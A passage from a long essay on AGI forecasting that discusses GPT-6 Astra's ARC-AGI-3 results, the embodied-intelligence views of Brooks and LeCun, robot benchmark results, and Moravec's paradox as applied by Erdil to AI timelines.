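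ARC Prize was also surprised that leading models tend either to fail a game or to do well. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The test's rules may exaggerate this pattern. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a model that would have succeeded at ten times the baseline counts as a failure.

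The action count also leaves out computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it. Leaving out computation is consistent with Chollet's formula, which doesn't count it either, but the cost matters to an employer.

A more serious gap in the measure is that it leaves out practice before the test. Chollet's definition penalises a system for what it already knows, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game itself. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, its performance would depend on much more experience than the score suggests. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI did this. Even if it did, the result would still have some value, since practice on games may help elsewhere, as it did in the experiment by Creus Castanyer and colleagues.

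### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but considers the games too limited to demonstrate AGI. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed way to win. A new employee, by contrast, often has to deal with colleagues who react differently from day to day and goals that nobody has settled.

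The games are also short, designed by ARC Prize to take people no more than about 20 minutes, and Astra can keep what it learns in its context window or in a summary. ARC-AGI-3 does not test the months of learning on the job that Patel thinks AI models lack, so he could accept the whole result without changing his estimated date.

Astra's results on other tests were less impressive. At launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as Sol. TNW reports that Astra gained about 80 points on long knowledge-work tasks but lost about as many on a test weighted by economic value. These results are a problem for Knoop's claim, reported by TBPN Digest, that ARC scores reveal new abilities before those abilities become useful. He cites reasoning models after ARC-AGI-1 and coding agents after ARC-AGI-2, and he may still be right about the third test, since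 he expects a delay. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

### Have the goalposts moved?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, a contributor to the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* (2026) predicted that Chollet would respond to high scores by releasing ARC-AGI-4 and accusing companies of gaming the test. After Astra's release, intenex argued on another forum that a system is effectively AGI if it passes the most famous test of progress towards AGI after the test's designers have repeatedly made it harder. Forrester makes a similar charge against independent experts in general.

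ARC Prize replies that it said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and the record supports this. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that we will know AGI is here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". By that standard, releasing a new version of the test after each success is part of the method. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that he also told Fast Company in spring 2026 that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize did not take that back when scores rose rapidly.

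Still, the critics have a point about how the public could interpret the tests. In its headline, Semafor promised a warning when AGI arrives, and a reader could reasonably assume that a perfect score would be that warning. ARC Prize also chooses tasks that current models fail, so a score near zero at launch is weak evidence of how far away AGI is. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, which could have suggested that decades of work remained, but Astra reached 62.7 percent less than six months later.

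Chollet's standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can prove that a task is impossible to create. Designers might give up too early or keep finding odd exceptions for years. Whether AI meets the standard also depends on which tasks are allowed. Folding laundry is easy for most people, so if physical tasks count, the standard could remain unmet long after AI has mastered every task done on a screen.

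Progress between versions is still visible by his standard, however. People needed about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first test, 5 minutes in the second and 8 minutes for a game in the third. The first two testers solved nearly everything, whereas the average tester in the third seems to have scored about half. ARC Prize is having to use tasks that ordinary people find less easy, as one would expect if the supply of easy ones were running out. As of September 2026 it had not announced a successor, but it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself, and few ordinary people would find either easy.

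### How Chollet's own estimate changed

In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) traces the remark to Chollet's belief that the industry was overindulging in large language models. The abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026 he and his colleagues still placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

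According to a press report in September 2026, he had roughly halved his estimate of the time left until AGI. This is consistent with his refusal to call Astra AGI, since a result can remove one obstacle and leave others. It is harder to reconcile with his 2024 remark, because o3 and Astra both came from the company he had blamed for the delay. He could answer that the models succeeded by reasoning about each new problem, which is close to what he had been asking for, and that training on more text would never have been enough.

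## Does intelligence need a body or a model of the physical world?

GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing down their rules. This works well when the same move always has the same effect, but few things in a physical setting such as a kitchen are that predictable. People who hold the embodied view think intelligence is based on coping with physical surroundings, but they make two separate claims. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that intelligence needs a body, while Yann LeCun argues that it needs a world model learned from sensory data, and a system could learn much of that model by watching video.

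### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s most AI researchers built programs that reasoned with symbols, such as "box", "banana" and "above", and assumed that a vision program would one day supply those symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that the right description of a scene depends on the task. A program that works out how a monkey can reach some bananas needs to know where the boxes are, but that doesn't help it decide whether the bananas are rotten.

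His alternative was the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. A chatbot would not qualify, because its input and output are typed text.

Brooks built his robots from layers that each connect sensing directly to movement. The first layer of a robot called Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, so Allen retreated when anyone approached. A second layer made it wander in random directions, and a third made it head for distant places. The lower layers kept working when Brooks added the higher ones.

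The robot Allen did not need a stored picture of the room because, Brooks argued, "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to look often enough. Brooks accepted some internal models, and a later robot, Toto, built maps of its surroundings, but he thought designers relied on them far too much. LeCun, by contrast, wants a machine to predict what it would see before it acts.

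Brooks's method of building robot behaviours by hand, in layers, did not lead to anything like human intelligence. He admitted in 1990 that he did not know how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together, and today's leading robots run on large trained networks instead. This is evidence against building layers by hand, but a body could still be necessary for intelligence.

### How LeCun's architecture works

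In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and proposes a system with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module calculates how undesirable each state is, and an actor looks for the best sequence of actions. The system also has a short-term memory and a configurator, which prepares the other modules for the task at hand (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*).

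The system first encodes what it sees, x, as a list of numbers, s. The world model then predicts how s will change if the system takes an action, a:

s = encoder(x)

predicted next s = world model(s, a)

The actor can predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the world model. It chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a tray and assigns a penalty to the predicted result of each action. It predicts that pushing the mug will bring it closer, with a penalty of 2, but that a second push will leave it stuck against the tray's rim, with another penalty of 2. Lifting the mug has a penalty of 3, but the next action puts it in place with a penalty of 0. A robot that looked only one step ahead would push, but one that adds up both steps lifts, because lifting totals 3 and pushing totals 4. After the first action, it looks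 again and makes a new plan.

Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in its input would affect the cost. It can then improve a plan by adjusting the actions to lower that cost, rather than trying actions at random.

LeCun's most distinctive idea is that the world model should predict s and not the next image. A model that predicts every pixel of a street scene has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and rarely matters. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) trains the encoder and the predictor together to reduce

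error = distance between predicted next s and encoder(next x)

The encoder can then omit the leaves and keep the approaching car. But it could also reduce the error to zero without learning anything, by giving every image the same code. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA aims to prevent it.

### V-JEPA 2 and LeCun's company

Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested the idea on robot arms. Its researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the encoding of the missing parts. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the model correctly identified 77.3 percent of the movements in a set of short clips. When predicting the next action in a kitchen video, it had the right answer among its first five guesses 39.7 percent of the time.

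The researchers then added 62 hours of robot arm recordings so that the model could learn what the arm's actions do. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the resulting system could use planning to grasp and move objects in new environments. Meta gave success rates of 65 to 80 percent for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them elsewhere.

These results support LeCun's claim and weaken the strict form of Brooks's, since less than 0.01% of the training time involved a robot's body. But the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 its subgoals, such as a picture of the object in the gripper. It planned how to get from one picture to the next and did not have to work out which stages the job required, as it would to plan a meal.

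LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted at the time that the company had neither a product nor a research result. The closest thing to either was VL-JEPA, a model for understanding images and language that LeCun and some of his future colleagues had published in December 2025. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models with about a third as many decoding operations. LeMagIT did not consider the performance itself remarkable.

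AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said that the project "starts with fundamental research" and won't produce quick revenue, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026.

Other companies build world models that do generate pixels. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that produces up to a minute of video and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions. World Labs expects such models to help robots plan, and reports that Atlas improves with more training computation. If World Labs is right, LeCun could be correct that AI needs world models but wrong about how to build them.

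### How much data does a child see?

LeCun often supports his position with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A large language model is trained on about 10^14 bytes of text, which is nearly all the public text there is. A person reading eight hours a day would need several hundred thousand years to finish it. Because a small child gets as much data from sight, LeCun concludes that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

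The calculation is a useful answer to people who say AI models need vastly more data than children do. They usually count only the words a child hears. If they also counted what the child sees, much of the difference in quantity would disappear.

But the 2 megabytes a second is a rough guess, based on each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carrying one byte a second. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes per fibre, and concluded that a four-year-old had seen fifty times as much data as the largest language models were trained on.

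Raw bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes, as many bytes as in all the text a person could read in about 30 years at eight hours a day, and learns almost nothing from it. If what a child sees could be compressed a hundredfold without losing anything important, and text only fourfold, the child would have about 10^12 bytes and the language model about 2.5 × 10^13, over twenty times as many. These compression rates are only illustrations, but they show that either the child or the model could easily have more useful information.

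LeCun replies that redundancy helps, because a system can learn only from data in which some parts predict others. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that a system gets a few bits of feedback from an occasional reward, up to 10,000 bits from a label supplied by a person, and millions of bits from predicting the next frames of a video. This is a good argument for training on video, but the estimate does not measure how many of those millions of bits concern anything worth knowing, and JEPA itself discards most of them.

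V-JEPA 2 is also a problem for the argument. It was trained on a million hours of video, more than sixty times what a four-year-old has seen, yet it cannot do most of what a four-year-old can. LeCun could answer that a child chooses where to look, handles things and sees what happens, whereas internet video is edited and watched passively. That seems plausible, but it would mean that the number of bytes is not what matters.

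A more serious objection to LeCun's calculation is that children who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data it includes and still grow up fully intelligent. They learn about objects through touch, hearing and movement, so his broader claim about sensory data may still be correct, but a child does not need the 10^14 bytes he calculated.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Most of the leading robot systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on web text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots. These systems' results in 2026 depend heavily on who chose the tasks and how much the robot had practised.

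*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent test, compared eight AI systems on real robots at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia and factories in China, between September 17 and October 28, 2026. Local operators made up tasks with whatever objects were there and ran two systems on each task without knowing which was which. Before a separate test, the researchers gave five vision-language-action models 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the same place and on the same robot.

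*HEIR* (2026) reports a smaller test of household tasks. Released models failed so often without further training that testing them was uninformative, so its figures are for models fine-tuned on the project's own data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at the company Physical Intelligence give a more optimistic picture in *π0.7*, based on tests of their own model.

| Test | Practice on the task | Success rate |
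|---|---|---|
| Tasks made up at 124 sites (Nguyen and colleagues) | None | 13% or less for every system in every type of task |
| Best model on a two-armed robot, five tasks (Nguyen and colleagues) | 100 demonstrations each | 94% |
| Humanoid robot, five tasks (Nguyen and colleagues) | 100 demonstrations each | 0% for every model |
| Moving household objects (*HEIR*) | Fine-tuning | 37 to 68%, depending on the model |
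| Familiar tasks (Ai and colleagues) | In the training data | Often above 90% |
| New tasks, or familiar ones on a new robot (Ai and colleagues) | None that they collected on purpose | 60 to 80% |

The 13 percent and 60 to 80 percent results could both be right. Ai and colleagues chose their own tasks and robots, and their model was not in RoboColosseum, which included an older one from the same company. But tasks that a robot's developers did not choose are better evidence of how it would do in a stranger's home.

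Systems also did much worse on harder tasks. In the test without practice, they completed 30.7 percent of attempts at the tasks operators rated easiest and 0.4 percent at the hardest. On the hardest tasks, they seemed to fail well before the end. Models could also get stuck at different points in the same task. After 100 demonstrations of closing a laptop, one model got the lid almost shut in 24 of 25 attempts but completed the task in only seven. Another began to lower the lid every time but failed to get it halfway down in 24 attempts.

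The humanoid's tasks included carrying a box, folding a towel and loading clothes into a washing machine. No model completed any of them even once. The average model met between 13 and 23 percent of the criteria for partial progress.

π0.7 has done some things that are harder to dismiss. Ai and colleagues had it fold a shirt with a heavy pair of robot arms that had never folded laundry in its training data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never tried this on those arms, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time by remote control. The model used a vertical grip that suited the new arms better than the tilted grip people had used on the smaller robot.

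π0.7 could not, however, cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, because the task takes several stages and up to five minutes. A person had to talk it through the steps, after which the researchers could train another model to give the same instructions. Ai and colleagues also concede that they can't say for certain which tasks were new to π0.7, because its training data contains so many related scenes, a difficulty that developers of language models share.

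Some of these results required surprisingly little robot data. An earlier model, π0.5, learned from about 400 hours of recordings of the mobile robots it was tested on, as well as data from other robots and the web. Physical Intelligence reports that the model followed instructions correctly 86 percent of the time under familiar conditions. Leaving out recordings of other robots in many homes cut this to 66 percent, while leaving out the web data made no difference. The drop suggests that what a model learns from one robot body transfers to another. Web data may still be useful, because π0.5 was built on a model that had already learned from the web.

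Some robots already do paid work. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders says each new version has been faster and more reliable, but it still employs a team that intervenes remotely. Occasional help is manageable in a warehouse but would be more of a nuisance at home, where errors also add up. A robot with a 70 percent chance of completing each of three unfamiliar chores has a 34 percent chance of completing all three.

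### What the robot results mean for the embodied view

If the embodied view is right, we would expect these failures even when AI models can do advanced maths. But two findings do not fit the view's stricter versions.

RoboColosseum also tested three general models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which their developers sell mostly for work on a computer. In 901 comparisons with models trained specifically to control robots, the general model made more progress on the task 394 times and the robot model 265 times, with 242 ties. On average, Opus 5.5 and Astra were ahead by about 12 and 11 percentage points, while Grok was behind by 7.5. If learning from text and images did little for physical skill, the robot models should have won easily. Still, we do not know whether Anthropic and OpenAI also trained their models on robot data.

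The second finding is that predicting pixels helped π0.7. Before it acts, π0.7 can use a separate world model to generate pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That world model started as an image generator, so it predicts pixels, which LeCun advises against. Its pictures improved shirt folding and were essential for a task in which the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what it had seen in training. This supports LeCun's view that robots benefit from predicting the future. It is also evidence against his view that predicting pixels is a waste, although an abstract model might have done the same job with less computation.

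### World models inside language models

A language model might also form a world model from text alone. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. The model evidently represented the board internally and used that representation to predict moves.

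Such world models can be patchy. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid routes nearly every time, but the map reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not and could not exist. When the researchers closed one percent of the real streets, which a driver who knew the city would have driven around, the model's success rate fell from nearly 100 to 67 percent.

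LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model is therefore too strong if it means they have none. It is more plausible as a claim about physics. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, whereas the path of a spilled drink depends on many things that nobody writes down. Khoja and Hiscott reported near-chance scores on physical intuition in 2025, which also supports the narrower claim.

People who hold the embodied view can also say that language models get their understanding from text written by people who learned about the world through their bodies. This seems right, but it considerably weakens the embodied view. If a machine can learn from text what people learned through their bodies, it needs its own body only to learn things that people know but have never described, such as how tightly to hold a wet glass.

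### People who can hardly move

Some people are fully intelligent although they have never been able to use their bodies in the usual way. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan was born with cerebral palsy so severe that he could not speak or use his hands. He typed with a pointer attached to his head and won a major British literary prize in 1987. Stephen Hawking is a weaker example because his paralysis began in adulthood, after he had learned about the world in the ordinary way.

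Nolan's case is strong evidence that a mind can develop without handling objects or moving around. But he could see, hear and feel, and he had some control over his head. No one has grown up without any perception or movement, so we can't test the claim in its most extreme form.

Brooks could add that Nolan had a human brain, which evolved to control a body. Bodies would then have been necessary for our ancestors to evolve intelligence, but not for each individual to develop it. A developer could then hope to replace that inheritance with design or training data, as Meta tried to do with a million hours of video.

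### Work that needs no body

Much office work and research is done on a computer. AI models without bodies already complete some software tasks that take skilled people sixteen hours or more, so the embodied view is wrong if it means that difficult reasoning requires physical experience. Many sciences depend on experiments, but a model could plan them and a technician could carry them out.

The embodied view can therefore affect a forecast in two ways. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, the robot results count directly. If it doesn't, they matter only where a lack of physical understanding also causes mistakes in desk work. An engineer judging whether a bracket will bend might need that understanding, while an accountant probably would not. Developers could also use a capable desk-based AI to design better robots, although physical trials of those robots would still take time.

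### LeCun's and Brooks's dates

LeCun's estimate for human-level AI is earlier than his criticism of language models might suggest. In October 2024 he said that getting his whole architecture to work would take years, if not a decade, which puts human-level AI in the mid-2030s or somewhat before. He would count a system as progress if it learned from video how objects behave and used that to plan in places it had never seen. A system like V-JEPA 2 that worked out its own subgoals should move his estimate earlier, but a language model's higher exam score would not change it.

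Brooks expects it to take longer. In January 2018, he predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048. He did not expect one that understands people as a six-year-old does within his lifetime, which he defined as ending in 2050.

In 1990 he already wanted machines to do fairly simple things reliably in messy, changing surroundings before researchers moved on to sophisticated ones. He used the word "puzzlitis" for researchers' habit of proving that a system is general by picking the most obscure problem it can solve. By that standard, Astra's success on the ARC games is not very impressive, but a robot that could tidy any kitchen, day after day, without a remote team would be.

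## Does Moravec's paradox predict which abilities come last?

Brooks's low opinion of puzzles fits Moravec's paradox, the observation from the early decades of AI that machines often do well at what people find hard, such as algebra, and badly at what people find easy, such as seeing and walking. If the paradox holds in general, a forecaster can predict the order in which AI will acquire abilities. The most ordinary ones will come last and so determine when AGI arrives.

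In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests, but that engineers would find it difficult or impossible to build a machine that sees and moves as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. For about a billion years, animals that acted quickly and correctly on unclear perceptions tended to outcompete others for food, space and mates. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it, and Moravec thought it seems hard only for that reason. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage in a dialogue, where one speaker doubts that slow, deliberate reasoning is easy in itself.

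### The genome argument

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that a skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't adequately explain how hard it is for computers. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's own explanation starts from how much evolution could have passed on to humans.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one stores a byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the information in the human genome at about 400 megabytes, so

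100 terabytes ÷ 400 megabytes = 250,000

The genome is far too small to specify the strength of every connection between neurons in the brain. It has room only for the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts. Evolution therefore acted somewhat like an engineer who decides how to build and train a neural network. Moravec was wrong to write as if the brain contained a billion years of experience.

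People must then learn most of what they know after birth. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second for the whole brain. Over the first 30 years of life, the total is

10^23 to 10^25 operations

Erdil judged that the leading AI models of 2024 already used at least as much computation as the human brain, and far more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. It has worse ones for others, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

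Erdil expects the brain's advantage over AI to be largest in skills that evolved long ago and are very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as perception and movement. Communication does not meet both conditions, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others communicate badly. General reasoning is too new for evolution to have refined it much. He also expects AI to do well wherever developers can supply far more examples than a person encounters in a lifetime.

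That last condition makes the argument hard to test on robots. Robots may be clumsy because evolution gave people excellent algorithms for movement, or because developers have so few recordings of robots to train on. Erdil concedes that AI's weakness at some tasks isn't decisive evidence that evolution found a better design.

### The gap between ordinary and excellent people

Nobody can directly measure how much evolution has refined a skill, so Erdil suggests using the gap between the best people and the median person after the same amount of training as a proxy. Long and strong selection leaves nearly everyone close to the best available design, so the smaller the gap, the later AI should master the skill. For example, one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, but metabolic efficiency never varies that much between people. People also judge difficulty by this gap,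 which is why chess looks harder than using a fork.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Erdil compared a chess player rated 1200, an ordinary club player, with a world champion rated 2800. By the standard rating formula, the club player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(1600 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.0001

or about one point in 10,000 games. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to get from one level to the other. Sprinters differ far less.

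But this example doesn't meet Erdil's own condition, because champions have usually trained far longer than club players. Manual skills such as violin playing have the same problem. A concert violinist is enormously better than an average amateur, but unless we know how much of the gap comes from practice, we can't say whether the proxy implies that violin playing will come early or late.

### How the predictions have fared

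In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of maths and scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no manual skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to take longer to automate. Teachers and pharmacists also mostly work in person, but he didn't think their jobs demanded much dexterity.

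Software fits the prediction best. METR's time horizons for Anthropic's models, measured mostly on software tasks, more than tripled between December 2025 and May 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. GPT-5 got full marks for maths on the ten-ability score in 2025, though the maths test stops at calculus. Dexterous work has lagged, as Erdil expected, and in autumn 2026 the robots in RoboColosseum still failed most tasks they had not practised.

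These successes are weak evidence for his theory because they were already likely when he wrote. OpenAI had previewed its reasoning model o3 earlier that month, language models could already write code, and roboticists had known for decades that robots were clumsy.

His predictions about research and management were bolder, and the evidence for them is mixed. AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but mostly as an assistant. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real shop and café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

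The idea that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer explains these results at least as well. Under both explanations, AI should master maths and code before plumbing. The predictions differ for abstract work that is hard to check, such as designing a study or assessing a philosophical argument. If Erdil's theory is right, AI should master such work fairly early, because the reasoning it needs is recent in evolutionary terms. In late 2026, METR found models weak at both of these tasks, which favours the explanation based on checking.

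*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses Erdil's theory to score more than 19,000 job tasks. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. This order matches Erdil's but does not confirm it, because three AI models assigned the scores using instructions that described his theory. Schaal acknowledges that examples in those instructions may have influenced the result for software. He also did not check the scores against the tasks AI later automated.

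### Agency and common sense as old skills

Most office jobs require little advanced maths, but they require people to make a plan, notice when it is failing and change it. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a March 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, Erdil called this ability agency and treated it, along with common sense, as the kind of skill that evolution has refined. People overlook it because nearly everyone has it to some extent, and by his proxy it should be hard for AI.

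One of Erdil's examples came from Colin Fraser, who devises small tests of language models. Ten files are available, and one of them, chosen at random, contains a password worth $3. Opening a file costs $1. Finding the password costs $5.50 on average, so a sensible player doesn't start. The models usually began opening files and lost money. Erdil saw no clear trend of improvement in such abilities to extrapolate. Instead he made a rough guess based on how much useful computation evolution might have done, which allowed for very late dates.

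But his theory doesn't settle whether agency comes early or late. In December he had put parts of senior management among the early tasks, because large-scale management is new and managers differ enormously in ability. Yet much of a manager's work is making and changing plans, which he put among the late tasks in March. He could say that strategy is new and following through is old, but then a forecaster would have to split every job into old and new parts before applying the theory.

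In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30 percent chance that this happens within ten. His main argument was economic. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. Revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past average rate, but he expected growth to slow substantially.

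Moravec's paradox gave Erdil another reason to expect a late date. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but they were only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on skills the brain performs well. He concluded that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computing power as the brains that do it now. He thought a natural point for this to happen was when AI's total computing power exceeds that of all human brains.

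He projected that $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 operations a second in 20 years. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, so his projection implies a doubling roughly every 1.4 years. Assuming steady growth and 8 billion people, the date depends on which part of his range for the brain we use.

| Operations per second in one brain | In all human brains | AI overtakes in about |
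|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 8 × 10^23 | 2035 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 2040 |
| 10^16 | 8 × 10^25 | 2044 |

Using all human brains probably sets the threshold too high, since many people do work that can't be done remotely. If only a tenth of people do remote work, each date moves four or five years earlier. AI could also need less computing power than the workers it replaces, because developers can train a model once and copy it. Erdil replied that AI already had this advantage in 2025 and still earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, roughly the world's average output per person.

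### Replies to Erdil's forecast

Barnett, Erdil's colleague on the podcast, pointed out that AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and then maths. He suggested that if only agency and one or two other abilities remained, they might take another 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that computing power had grown about a billionfold over the previous decade, and that developers could not repeat this growth. He also thought that each success exposed weaknesses nobody had paid attention to.

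Barnett also asked why Erdil did not "update all the way", since his estimates kept getting shorter. In November 2023 Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job to be 40 years away. On the podcast he said 30, and in an essay a month later he gave 20 for full automation of remote work, though the questions differ slightly. A forecaster who expects to lower his estimate again should lower it now, but Erdil said that he had not revised often enough to show a bias.

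Erdil also said that rapid improvement at games, especially ones for which a model had no walkthrough, would shift his view. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026 comes close to this. But those games are short and have fixed rules, so he could reasonably want to see success at longer ones.

Erdil does not appear to have published a new median since April 2025. Some forecasters who already expected AGI sooner than he did have moved their dates even earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. This doesn't refute Erdil's theory, because he also expected AI to master software early.

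Office tasks that take many steps are a better test of agency. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) contains 108 of them. In one, a model has to prepare an expense claim from emails, bank records and a written policy, and revise it if a new email arrives. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and scored 54.8 percent with partial credit. Models were particularly bad at working out facts that the instructions left unstated and at keeping track of many items. This supports Erdil's view that agency lags behind maths. But models have been improving, and the best already scored about 80 percent on the original OSWorld, which has shorter tasks.

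### Does the paradox rest on selected examples?

In early 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody had ever tested the paradox. His *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly suggests that a task's difficulty for people barely correlates with its difficulty for machines, and that people remember the surprising cases.

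This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is zero. If researchers forget 90 of the tasks that are easy for both and 90 of those that are hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 220 is −0.82.

This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, in which people and machines have opposite strengths. Erdil makes the weaker claim that difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI, and he rejects the idea that the two are unrelated. But he also chose his examples by hand, and his proxy still needs to be tested on tasks chosen by someone who doesn't know how AI does on them.

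In the available comparisons, people and AI models do not show opposite strengths. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) measured how hard each puzzle was for people and for three AI models, relative to other puzzles of the same type. The five types included mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The average correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for a model was between 0.59 and 0.72, about the same as between two models. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the strongest models shown completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that should take more than 163 minutes. Neither study compares reasoning with physical skill, so neither tests Moravec's original claim.

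Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked on closed tasks with exact rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about law or science draws on common sense, so Narayanan suspects that machines may not be able to learn abstract reasoning without the skills that evolved earlier. If he is right, scientific research could take much longer to automate than Erdil expects.

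His main counterexample is computer vision, which people used to cite in support of the paradox. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips. Computers therefore learned to recognise objects, an ancient skill, years before they learned to converse fluently, a much newer one. Erdil could answer that recognising objects is only part of seeing, and that the best models of 2025 still had poor physical intuition.

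Narayanan warns that a breakthrough in robotics like the one in computer vision could come at any time. Most of the ideas behind the vision breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book, and nobody could have predicted the 24-year delay from how long ago vision evolved. Even if plumbing comes last, the paradox does not predict whether it will follow accountancy by one year or thirty.

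## Is human intelligence general in the first place?

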